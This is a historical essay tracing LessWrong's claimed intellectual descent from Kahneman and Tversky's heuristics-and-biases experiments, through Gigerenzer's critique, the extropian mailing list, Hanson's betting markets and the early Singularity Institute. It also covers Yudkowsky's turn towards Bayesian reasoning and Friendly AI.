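# LessWrong, the heuristics-and-biases literature, and the spread of rationalist ideas to AI safety organisations

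## Research on judgment from 1969 to 2002, and what descent from it would mean

LessWrong is an internet forum that the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members call themselves rationalists because they aim to form accurate beliefs and act well on them, and because they are interested in how human reasoning goes wrong. The name is unrelated to the philosophical rationalism of Descartes. They were also among the first to worry about what very capable artificial intelligence might do. Commentators often claim that LessWrong descends from the psychology of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who began to study errors of judgment together in Israel in 1969. They also often claim that LessWrong staffed the organisations that work on AI safety, which is research and policy meant to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm.

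This history also involves three organisations and a movement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at Oxford that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) split off from MIRI in 2012 to teach reasoning in workshops. Effective altruism (EA), which took its name in 2011, is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways to do the most good.

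### What "descent" could mean

The word "descends" can refer to at least three relations between a group and its supposed ancestors. Each requires different evidence, and one can hold without the others.

Descent through texts, in which the later people read the earlier ones, is the easiest kind to establish. Citations are evidence of it, but retold experiments are better evidence, because a writer who reproduces a study's wording and percentages has probably had the paper, or a close account of it, at hand. In a clear case from before the forum existed, Yudkowsky (2006) named the "heuristics and biases program" on the first page of *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* and urged it on anyone who assesses dangers to humanity. He then retold a question about the letter R and the whole of a problem about a woman called Linda, including the sample size. This establishes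 what one author had read but not what the forum's members read, since a person can pick up the vocabulary of bias from Yudkowsky without ever opening a psychology journal.

Descent through personal ties means that people taught, hired or funded one another, or wrote together. The evidence is in CVs, acknowledgments, staff lists and grant records. A historian of science would usually look for these ties first, but may find none even where later writers read the earlier research extensively.

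Descent through methods means that the later group still does what the earlier one did. Kahneman and Tversky ran experiments in which they asked people a question, varied one feature of it between groups, and compared the answers with a right answer that they could count or calculate. Showing this kind of descent would require experiments, or at least records of judgments scored against outcomes, and essays about other people's experiments do not qualify, however accurate they are.

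The claim about staffing needs a different kind of evidence, about where people worked and how they got there. The strong version is that most AI safety staff came to the organisations through a single pipeline from LessWrong or EA. Someone could have come that way without having heard of Tversky, so the claim about staffing could be true and the claim about intellectual descent false, or the reverse.

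### Three heuristics

In 1969, Kahneman invited Tversky to talk to his seminar about practical uses of research on judgment. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a one-page retrospective, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) recalled that they began discussing errors of judgment straight afterwards and kept doing so for more than 13 years. They had their main hypotheses very early, but testing them took years and thousands of hours of participants' time. They spent most of 1973 writing and rewriting a summary, which *Science* published in September 1974.

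In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) proposed that people seldom work out probabilities. Instead, people answer an easier question and use that answer in place of the probability. Such a shortcut is a heuristic, and the systematic error it produces is a bias. Tversky and Kahneman compared these shortcuts to the way people judge distance, which depends partly on how sharply they see an object. That rule is sensible because distant things do look blurred, but on a hazy day it makes everything seem too far away. The heuristics of judgment are likewise "quite useful" in general but sometimes lead to errors. Several of these errors persisted when the experimenters paid for correct answers, so wishful thinking does not explain them.

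Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people wrongly think that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because it is easier to search memory by first letter. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) reported a later test that showed the mistake without a dictionary. They asked 52 students to estimate how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" would appear in four pages of a novel, about 2,000 words. Another 53 students estimated how many seven-letter words would have "n" as their sixth letter. Every word of the first kind is also one of the second kind, so the second number cannot be smaller, but the median estimates were 13.4 for "ing" and 4.7 for "n".

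Representativeness is the habit of judging how likely something is to belong to a class by how much it resembles a typical member. The experimenters gave people short personality sketches and told them that the sketches were drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. One set of participants was told that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other that it had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Participants then estimated the probability that each sketch described an engineer. Both sets gave essentially the same answers, although the first had far more reason to expect engineers. Without a sketch, participants used the proportions correctly and answered 70% and 30%. But when a sketch said only that a man called Dick was 30, married, able and well liked, which gave no hint of his profession, both sets ignored the proportions and answered 50%.

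Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to stay too close to whatever number the person started from. In one experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100 that had no bearing on the question that followed. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. The starting point can also come from a person's own calculation. High school students given five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which is 40,320, gave a median of 2,250, while others who saw the same product in ascending order gave 512.

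Tversky and Kahneman also reported that trained researchers make the same kinds of mistake when they think intuitively. Statistical training protected them against the crude errors, such as believing that black is due after a run of red at roulette, and much less against subtle ones. (Whether anybody can train such errors away later became CFAR's question.)

### The Linda experiment

The programme's best-known demonstration appeared in the 1983 paper. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, that she majored in philosophy, and that as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They were then shown eight statements about her present life. Five were filler: she teaches in an elementary school; she works in a bookstore and takes yoga classes; she is a psychiatric social worker; she belongs to the League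 of Women Voters; she sells insurance. The three that mattered were: Linda is active in the feminist movement; Linda is a bank teller; Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

A first group of 88 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembles the typical member of each class. As the experimenters intended, 85% of them put the feminist above the feminist bank teller and the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. That order is acceptable as a ranking of resemblance but impossible as a ranking of probability. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. In general, $P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$. This is the conjunction rule, and Tversky and Kahneman called its violation in a direct comparison the conjunction fallacy.

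The experimenters expected people who saw both statements in one list to notice. Hardly anyone did, so they then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to change people's minds.

| Version of the problem | Participants | Judged the feminist bank teller more probable, or bet on her |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements; no training in statistics | 88 | 89% |
| Rank eight statements; graduate and medical students with some statistics | 53 | 90% |
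| Rank eight statements; doctoral students in decision science | 32 | 85% |
| Choose between the two critical statements | 142 | 85% |
| Rate each critical statement from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Rate, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate from 1 to 9; graduate students with several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

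Some of these versions address the objection that people who see the two statements side by side may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller but no feminist", in which case their answer breaks no rule. The rating scale gave them no reason to read it that way, and the "whether or not" wording was meant to rule it out. Violations fell from 82% to 57% under that wording, so part of the original effect may have come from how people read the statement, but a majority still got it wrong. In a further test, 58 students saw the correct argument next to a bad one, which said that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller because she resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The bad argument convinced 65% of them. When the experimenters removed the personality sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everybody obeyed the rule, which is good evidence that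 resemblance caused the violations.

The paper also reported the same error in problems other than Linda. In one game, a die with four green faces and two red ones would be rolled 20 times, and players could win $25 if the sequence they picked appeared. One choice was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, which seems more typical of a mostly green die but can appear only when the shorter sequence does too. Of 125 students playing for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence. The problem didn't contain the words "probable" or "and". When 103 physicians ranked symptoms by probability, an average of 91% made the same error across the problems.

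At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, some of the 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break. This result matters particularly for people who write about the future, because adding details to a scenario makes it more persuasive but less likely. Yudkowsky retold this study too in 2006.

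People made the error less often when they estimated counts instead of percentages. In a problem about a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack. When the question was worded as "how many of the 100 participants", 25% made this error. The figure fell to 11% when people first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Switching to counts reduced the error more than bets, arguments or doctoral training in decision science had in the Linda problem. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting lets people picture one group as part of another. Eight years later, this effect became central to a dispute.

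### Bayes' theorem and the taxi problem

The engineers and lawyers raise a question that the conjunction rule cannot answer: how much should a description change one's mind? The rule for this is Bayes' theorem. For a hypothesis $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

$P(H)$ is the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence, and $P(H \mid E)$ is its probability afterwards. $P(E \mid H)$ is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

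Tversky and Kahneman's taxi problem, from a 1982 chapter, illustrates the theorem. A taxi hits somebody at night and drives off. In this city, 85% of the taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the taxi was blue, and in a test under the same conditions, the witness names the right colour 80% of the time. How probable is it that the taxi was blue?

It is tempting to answer 80%. But the witness can say "blue" in two ways. The cab may be blue and the witness right, which has a probability of 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12. Or the cab may be green and the witness wrong, with a probability of 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17. The first is what we want, as a share of both:

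$$\frac{0.12}{0.12 + 0.17} = \frac{0.12}{0.29} \approx 0.41$$

So the cab was probably green, even though the witness was fairly reliable. The testimony considerably raised the probability of blue, from 15% to 41%, but blue cabs are so rare that the witness's mistaken reports of blue would still outnumber the correct ones. The 15% is the base rate, and psychologists call ignoring it base-rate neglect. The engineer-and-lawyer participants made this error. Before they read a sketch, the odds on an engineer were 7 to 3 in one group and 3 to 7 in the other. The sketch, however informative it is, should multiply both odds by the same factor, so the first group's odds should have remained $(7/3)^2$, or about 5.4, times the second group's, but the two groups gave about equal odds.

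The programme needed this mathematics because a bias is a departure from a standard, which researchers have to specify. Sometimes the standard is a fact, such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. But Linda does not exist, so there is no fact about her job. Tversky and Kahneman compared themselves to students of perception, who compare an object's apparent size with its measured size. They conceded that the analogy is limited, because people who know different things may properly give different probabilities to the same event. Probability theory can still restrict how one person's probabilities fit together. The conjunction rule was so useful to them because it can show that a person has made an error even when nobody knows the right probability.

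Tversky and Kahneman considered consistency necessary but not sufficient, though. They imagined a gambler who believes that each head makes tails more likely on the next toss. His probabilities could be consistent with each other and still conflict with his belief that earlier tosses don't affect later ones. They wanted a person's judgments to fit everything else the person believes, and admitted that no formal procedure can check this.

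A Bayesian treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them by Bayes' theorem. Kahneman and Tversky took that ideal from decision theorists, citing Leonard Savage and Bruno de Finetti, and used it as a standard for assessing people's judgments, but they doubted its value as a guide to one's own thinking. In their 1983 paper, they quoted the statistician Dennis Lindley's hope that inside every incoherent person a coherent one is trying to get out, and rejected it, suspecting "that incoherence is more than skin deep". They added that biases make the rules harder to apply without undermining their authority. A movement that urges people to become better Bayesians may therefore have taken its list of errors from Kahneman and Tversky but its ideal from someone else.

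### Gigerenzer's objections and the reply

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected to the standard that psychologists used to judge people's answers. Many statisticians, known as frequentists, hold that probability is about how often something happens in a long series of cases, so a single case has no probability. Richard von Mises wrote that the phrase, applied to one event, "has no meaning at all for us". In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) applied this view to the Linda problem. Linda is one woman, so on the frequentist view, people who thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller broke only a Bayesian rule, not a law of probability. Gigerenzer argued that psychologists had presented a single contested school as the norm for everybody.

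His experimental evidence concerned questions about frequencies. The clearest example is a medical problem in which one person in 1,000 has a disease and a test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. When 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School were asked for the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease, nearly half answered 95%, and only 18% gave the Bayesian answer of about 2%. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby gave the original problem to Stanford students, and 12% answered correctly. They then rewrote it in counts, saying that one in 1,000 people has the disease and tests positive, and that 50 of every 1,000 healthy people also test positive. With this version, 76% found the answer, about one in 51. When students were given a grid of 100 squares to mark, 92% did. The new wording also included some information missing from the original, but results from other versions persuaded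 Cosmides and Tooby that the counts explained most of the improvement.

Counts of this kind are now known as natural frequencies, and they also work on the taxi problem. Out of 100 cabs, 15 are blue, and the witness calls 12 of them blue. The other 85 are green, and the witness calls 17 of them blue. So 12 of the 29 cabs the witness calls blue really are blue, which people can work out without Bayes' theorem. Gigerenzer reported similar improvements on other problems. In a study by Klaus Fiedler, violations in the Linda problem fell from between 83% and 91% to about 20% when he asked how many of a group of such women were bank tellers. In another case, people felt 67% sure of their answers to quiz questions on average but got only 52% right. When they were asked how many of the last 50 they had got right, they guessed 52%, and the true figure was 53%.

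A second criticism concerned language. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) noted that the *Oxford English Dictionary* gives "probable" meanings that have little to do with mathematics, such as "plausible" and "having an appearance of truth". In several studies, between 20% and 50% of participants seem to have taken "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist. He argued that working out what a speaker probably means is intelligent, and that psychologists who look only at the words "probable" and "and" mistake it for a fallacy. He made the same complaint about the taxi problem. Tversky and Kahneman had applied Bayes' theorem to the numbers and declared one answer correct, whereas Michael Birnbaum had asked how an eyewitness decides what to report. A witness trying to avoid mistakes might, for instance, lean towards "green" in a city where most cabs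 are green, and then the 80% accuracy from the test might not apply to the night of the accident.

Finally, he thought the heuristics explained nothing, because they could be fitted to opposite results and so made no predictions. If people neglect base rates, one can call it representativeness, and if they give base rates too much weight, one can call it anchoring on the base rate.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied sharply in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*. They argued that, for single cases, the conjunction rule needs no theory of probability. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, then she is a bank teller, but the reverse does not follow. A frequentist may refuse to put a number on one man's chance of dying, but most people would call it a mistake to deny that he is less likely to die within a week than within a year. Kahneman and Tversky also noted that people had bet on the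 worse option, sometimes for real money, and argued that the different meanings of "probable" do not excuse this.

Kahneman and Tversky replied that their own studies had already found errors in judgments of frequency, since the questions about "ing" words and African countries concerned things that could be counted. By their count, only two of the twelve biases in the 1974 article concerned subjective probabilities of single events, while Gigerenzer counted thirteen biases, five of them with single-event examples. They had also reported the effect of asking for head counts in 1983, and Gigerenzer agreed that they had been the first to do so for the conjunction fallacy.

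They then ran a new experiment to separate the two explanations. They asked Stanford students to suppose that 1,000 women fit Linda's description. One group of 36 estimated both how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, and 64% of them followed the rule. Two other groups each saw only one of these questions, along with a filler question about teachers. The median estimate was in the range 13 to 20 among the 33 people asked about bank tellers, and "more than 50" among the 31 asked about feminist bank tellers. If frequencies alone cured the error, it should have disappeared in these groups too. The results suggest that it helps to see both categories together and notice that one contains the other.

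Gigerenzer replied that nobody in the separate groups had contradicted himself. That is true, but Kahneman and Tversky reasonably answered that no patient in a drug trial takes both the drug and the placebo, and we still learn which works better. They did concede some ground on base rates. Their original experiment had found that people made almost no use of them, but after two decades of further studies, a fair summary was that people generally give stated base rates too little weight but do not ignore them.

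The two sides disagreed less about the facts than their tone suggests. Both accepted that presenting problems as counts often reduces errors, and that judgments of frequency can also go wrong. On Linda, Kahneman and Tversky seem to have had the stronger argument, because the rule they relied on assumes so little that it is hard to find a reading of "probable" that justifies the bets. Gigerenzer had a stronger case on the medical test and the taxi, where the "correct" answer depends on unstated assumptions about sampling and witnesses. He also had a stronger case in demanding a theory of when each heuristic operates. Kahneman and Tversky did not offer one, and replied that much good psychology would also fail to meet that demand.

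Anyone who wants to state the probability of a unique event, such as human extinction in this century, has to reject von Mises's view that single events have no probability. Yudkowsky did so in 2006, but he overstated the evidence when he told his readers that the obvious manipulations "have already been tried, and the results found to be robust". That claim is defensible for the experiments with dice and bets. But in the Linda and heart-attack problems, asking for numbers of people instead of percentages or probabilities had removed most of the effect, as Kahneman and Tversky were the first to report.

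### The two volumes and the prize

By early 1983 more than 420 publications had cited the *Science* article, and editors had reprinted it in collections on economics, public policy and statistics. It probably reached readers outside psychology mainly through *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a 555-page collection that takes its title from the article and opens with it. Kahneman and Tversky edited the book in 1982 with Paul Slovic, a psychologist who worked on how people perceive risk. It also includes the taxi problem and work by many others on overconfidence and the perception of danger. An outsider could now get to know the field from one volume, without a university post or a supervisor.

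Thomas Gilovich, Dale Griffin and Kahneman edited a successor, *Heuristics and Biases*, published in 2002. Its first chapter is the Linda paper, *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Kahneman shared that year's Nobel prize in economics with the experimental economist Vernon Smith. Tversky had died in June 1996, the year his and Kahneman's reply to Gigerenzer appeared, and Nobel committees do not select people who have died.

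## Transhumanist mailing lists and the Singularity Institute, 1988 to 2005

Before LessWrong, several people in this history argued with one another on a mailing list for transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespan. The list belonged to the extropians, a largely Californian group that formed around *Extropy*, a journal first published in 1988. Its editor, the philosopher Max More, wanted articles on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), uploading (copying a mind onto a computer), nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and free markets. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) defined extropianism as the philosophy "that seeks to increase extropy", his word for intelligence, energy, growth and several other good things combined.

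### The extropians and their archive

The programmer Hal Finney (1996) recalled joining the original list in August 1991 and thought it had started around then. At first only paying members could read it, and the rules forbade them to copy posts to anyone else. When Yudkowsky (1999) learned from another member that nobody had archived the early days, he compared the loss to the burning of a great library. The public archive starts in July 1996, when the list moved to a new server. Finney was still rereading old posts in August 1996, so some private copies survived for a while, but very little evidence remains of what members discussed in the first five years.

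The later archive is much better. The searchable copy described in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026) began with about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 people over roughly eight years. The description repeats Wikipedia's list of notable members, including Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks. Posts by Yudkowsky and Hanson, and other members' replies to Bostrom, confirm that these three took part. The evidence is thinner for Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who later worked at FHI. A Mindplex magazine article, *An extropian festival* (2026), describes him as very active on the list in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

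Hanson (1996) doubted that the members shared More's principles. He suspected that their common ground was technical knowledge and a willingness to think carefully about the future. In December 1996, Finney wondered whether the principles should also mention critical thinking, since optimists can fall for attractive but misleading ideas. In *Go "Old Farts" Go!*, Hanson (1996) replied that he loved it when one person posted an enthusiastic analysis and others pointed out the holes. LessWrong's members later prized the same habit, which these extropians seem to have valued without drawing on psychology.

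### Hanson's betting markets

Hanson, who had degrees in physics and the philosophy of science, nevertheless knew of the psychologists' research by 1990, when he was a visiting researcher at the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation in Palo Alto. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) complained that universities reward researchers for telling a good story rather than for being right. He wrote that researchers therefore have little incentive to correct for cognitive biases, and cited the 1982 volume that Kahneman and Tversky had edited. So at least one of the people who shaped the rationalist movement knew of this research ten years before the Singularity Institute existed.

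Hanson's remedy was to let people bet on scientific questions. His article *Idea Futures*, published in *Extropy* in 1992, explained the scheme with coupons. A bank sells a pair of coupons for $1. One pays $1 if a person lands on Mars by 2020, and the other pays $1 if nobody does. Exactly one will pay, so the bank takes no risk, and the buyers can trade the two coupons separately. If the first coupon sells for 23 cents, the price implies a 23% chance of a landing. Somebody who thinks the chance is 40% expects to make 17 cents on each coupon at that price, and buying them will push the price up. Anyone can read the price as a summary of what the traders believe, and a trader who exaggerates loses money.

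Hanson thought such a market would have helped Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift most geologists dismissed in his lifetime. Wegener could have offered to bet at odds of 1 to 4, showing that he gave himself at least a 20% chance of vindication. His critics would have had to accept that figure or stake money against it. In the 1990 paper, Hanson discussed more than thirty possible problems. One was that a small market could not afford expert judges to settle the question. He proposed that the banks in that case gamble all the stakes in a lottery. Usually they would lose and the coupons would become worthless, but occasionally they would win enough to pay for a proper judgment, so traders would still have a reason to be honest.

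In each article, Hanson briefly mentioned a few biases, such as wishful thinking and overconfidence, before turning to incentives. He wanted institutions in which biased people would lose money to less biased ones. He ran no experiments on judgment and didn't propose training people to overcome their biases.

He then studied for a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology. His dissertation, finished in 1998, dealt with four puzzles, including persistent disagreement. This puzzle comes from a theorem the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If two people start from the same probabilities and revise them by Bayes' theorem, and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, then their estimates must be equal. People do go on disagreeing, so either they start from different probabilities or they are not reasoning in this way. In October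 2005, Hanson (2005) sent the successor to the extropian list a passage from a review by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It was about Kahneman and Tversky's distinction between inside forecasts, which start from the details of the case, and outside forecasts, which start from how similar cases turned out.

### Arguments about superintelligence

In November 1996, when he was 17, Yudkowsky wrote to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine (Yudkowsky 1996, *Nanotechnology*). Other extropians had talked about contacting this person, but none had. Yudkowsky wrote that technologies for enhancing intelligence would be far more powerful than nanotechnology. His interest in greater-than-human minds therefore goes back at least to his teens.

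The members disagreed about what such minds would do. In September 1996, one of them argued that a superintelligence would keep improving because it could understand and reprogram itself. Hanson asked why it would understand itself any better than people understand themselves, and why that understanding would lead to much improvement. Two years later, he tried to organise a discussion of the "singularity", the term the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised for the moment when technology produces intelligence greater than ours. Hanson collected the results in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998).

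Vinge had suggested that progress would speed up enormously because computers can run simulations faster than brains can. Hanson objected that progress had accelerated a great deal over the previous hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the previous century without much effect on economic growth. Finney answered that there might still be too little computing power to matter, and that in a few decades computers could have more of it than all human brains together. Hanson replied that even then the economy might double only every two years or so, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Hanson also expected AI to require a great many small insights, while Yudkowsky expected it to come from a few big breakthroughs. The two were still arguing about this ten years later.

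Other posts discussed whether anybody could predict what superhuman minds would do. One popular analogy compared people trying to understand them with insects trying to understand people. Finney pointed out that butterflies predict people well enough to avoid them, so people might also get some simple things right about superhuman minds. When Vinge joined the discussion, he committed himself to only two claims: superhuman intelligence looked plausible within a few years if technical progress continued, and progress after that would be harder to understand. He guessed that the change would be very sudden, but he thought the next most likely outcome was no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. Hanson replied "O.K. Uncle", having hoped for a theory precise enough to criticise.

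In December 1998, the argument turned to morality, and Yudkowsky took the opposite side from the one he is now known for. A member, apparently Bostrom, wanted to make sure that superintelligences would be kind to humans. Yudkowsky replied that this would be as immoral "as torturing little children to death". He thought the builders should leave moral questions to the machines, which could reason out the answers. He also warned that a rule protecting "humans" might define the word so rigidly that people would live for ever, screaming and unable to change or escape. Bostrom thought that the risk was slim and that good safeguards could reduce it, such as a clause letting people overrule the machine's other rules by democratic vote. *A double feature on the extropians* expresses surprise at how much of the modern debate about AI and existential risk the members had already covered in 1996. These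 exchanges support that observation for the speed of AI progress and, by 1998, for the problem of control.

Bostrom continued this work as an academic philosopher. In 2002 he published *Existential Risks*, a paper about events that would destroy intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He listed badly programmed superintelligence among these risks.

### SL4 and the Singularity Institute

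Yudkowsky's confidence in technology began in childhood. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle answered predictions of famine and exhausted resources. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that he grew up dividing people into scientists and engineers, who had made life better, and those who had opposed vaccination and steam engines. He distrusted anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits, because he assumed they wanted either applause or regulation.

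In 1997 Yudkowsky believed that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right. His *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) reconstructs the argument. He had reasoned that if life has meaning, a sufficiently intelligent machine will discover what is right and do it, and that if life has no meaning, nothing is lost whatever the machine does, so that case can be ignored. He later saw a mistake in the first case, because even if something really is right, it doesn't follow that every possible mind will care about it.

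Yudkowsky started a mailing list called SL4 in February 2000. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had invented to measure which future technologies a person could think about calmly. That October, he complained that almost everybody used the scale to say which technologies fascinated them. The members discussed ideas that were strange even by extropian standards. In December 2001, for example, they were arguing about Bostrom's new website on the simulation argument. According to the argument, at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can simulate their ancestors in detail, almost none of the survivors choose to do so, or we almost certainly live in such a simulation. In the same thread, one member reckoned that nearly all people who had stopped ageing would still die in accidents within about 1,200 years, unless they gave up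 their physical bodies.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Two months earlier, he had rushed out a new version of a design document called *Coding a Transhuman AI*. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he announced that the Institute was studying "seed AI", which would understand and improve itself, and "Friendly AI", which would have benevolent goals. It was also starting to urge other projects to adopt Friendly AI, but its long-term purpose was to bring about the singularity directly. In October 2001, Yudkowsky put the most likely date for this between 2008 and 2010, with his probability curve falling below 5% at 2005 and 2020 (Yudkowsky 2001).

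The founders knew about the problem of making AI friendly, but Yudkowsky later said that he had not really believed he could fail at it. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) dates the change to late 2002, when he worked out what his 1997 designs would have done and concluded that, if built, they would have killed everybody. He finally understood, he wrote, that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his arguments and intentions were. He had been treating his own ignorance as a reason for hope, because nobody had shown that the plan would fail. But if only a tiny fraction of possible designs are safe, a builder who doesn't know how to find one should expect disaster. He decided to stop until he knew how to do it properly.

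He attributed this change to an "insight into optimization" rather than to the study of bias. The insight was a better understanding of how a process searches through possibilities and hits a particular target. One reader, apparently the AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected that anyone who tried to solve the safety problem without a concrete design would probably miss something important. Legg also thought that solving it this way would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a less careful group would build one first.

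### "My Bayesian Enlightenment"

Yudkowsky's *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008) is the fullest account of how he came to the psychology of judgment. It begins with a probability puzzle in which a mathematician on the street says that she has two children and that at least one of them is a boy. The usual answer for the probability that both are boys is 1/3, because three of the four equally likely combinations of older and younger child include a boy, and one of those three has two.

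Yudkowsky noticed that this is correct if you ask her whether at least one is a boy and she says yes. In the story, she volunteers the fact, and a mother of one boy and one girl could just as well have mentioned the girl. If he gave her an even chance of mentioning either child, Bayes' theorem produced

$$P(\text{two boys} \mid \text{she mentions a boy}) = \frac{\tfrac14 \times 1}{\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \tfrac12.$$

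Somebody told him that this was the Bayesian answer, and that orthodox statisticians would refuse to guess how likely she was to say one thing or the other. He was astonished that any other kind of statistics could exist. But a frequentist who accepts the assumption about what mothers say can also get 1/2. Out of 100 mothers of two, 25 have two boys and all of them mention a boy, while 50 have one of each and 25 of those mention the boy, so half of the mothers who mention a boy have two. Gigerenzer had made a similar point about the witness in the taxi problem.

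At this stage, Yudkowsky thought of Bayes' theorem as one useful tool among many. His "initiation into heuristics and biases" came when he found a web page that somebody had converted from a PowerPoint introduction to behavioural economics. It mentioned some results without references. He was so surprised that he emailed the author to ask whether the experiments were real, and the author sent him a scan of Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 paper. (He didn't give the title, but the order of the names suggests their paper on availability.)

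Yudkowsky knew of the 1982 volume but didn't read it for a while, because it wasn't online, he had no easy access to a university library, and he had plenty of other things to read. Emil Gilliam, a supporter of the Institute, bought it for him. Gilliam wrote in a comment under the essay that, in 2002 or 2003, he had been annoyed by Yudkowsky's joke that nothing was worth reading unless Google could find it. When Yudkowsky mentioned on a mailing list or in a chat room that he would like to read the book, Gilliam made it his donation to the Institute.

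Yudkowsky called the book "an important step". Until then he had relied on the kind of scientific common sense that the physicist Richard Feynman advised, and he learned from the book that there was a science of reasoning that went beyond it. He also noticed that the psychologists used Bayes' theorem as their standard of correct reasoning. But he said this moved his thinking only part of the way.

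The book that "did the trick" was *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Jaynes imagined designing a robot that would reason about uncertain things. He required it to express how plausible a statement is as a number, to agree roughly with common sense, and to reach the same number whenever it could work out an answer in more than one way. Building on a proof by another physicist, Richard Cox, he argued that the robot would have to follow the ordinary rules of probability, including

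$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid C) = P(A \mid C)\,P(B \mid A, C).$$

"A and B" means the same as "B and A", so the robot can also calculate this as $P(B \mid C)\,P(A \mid B, C)$. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by $P(B \mid C)$ gives Bayes' theorem. A reasoner who violates the theorem can therefore get two different answers to the same question. Yudkowsky concluded that the rules were "inviolable on pain of paradox", and that even a necessary shortcut has some downside. His conclusion is a little too strong, because Cox's proof needs further technical assumptions, as the computer scientist Joseph Halpern pointed out in 1999.

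Jaynes influenced Yudkowsky's plans for AI as well as his view of probability. The AI researchers Yudkowsky argued with each had a different idea about how to make a machine friendly, and each thought their own idea seemed good. Jaynes, by contrast, would solve a problem by several legitimate methods, show that the answers agreed, and find the step where somebody else had gone wrong. Yudkowsky decided to hold his designs to that standard and accept only what he understood well enough to see that it could not be done differently. None of his old theories passed, so he discarded them and began to study probability and decision theory, hoping to extend both to a machine that could modify itself.

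Yudkowsky took his ideal of reasoning mainly from Jaynes. Kahneman and Tversky had used probability theory to judge people's answers, whereas Jaynes presented it as the way any sound reasoner has to think. Jaynes used a robot as his example, which must have appealed to Yudkowsky because he wanted to build an artificial intelligence.

### The order of events

Yudkowsky warned that he often could not remember the order of events in his life, let alone the years, although he trusted his memory of what had caused what. For instance, he wasn't sure whether he read Jaynes's book before or after the shock of late 2002. The book came out in 2003, but he may have read a draft earlier, because drafts had been on the internet for years and he liked to read online.

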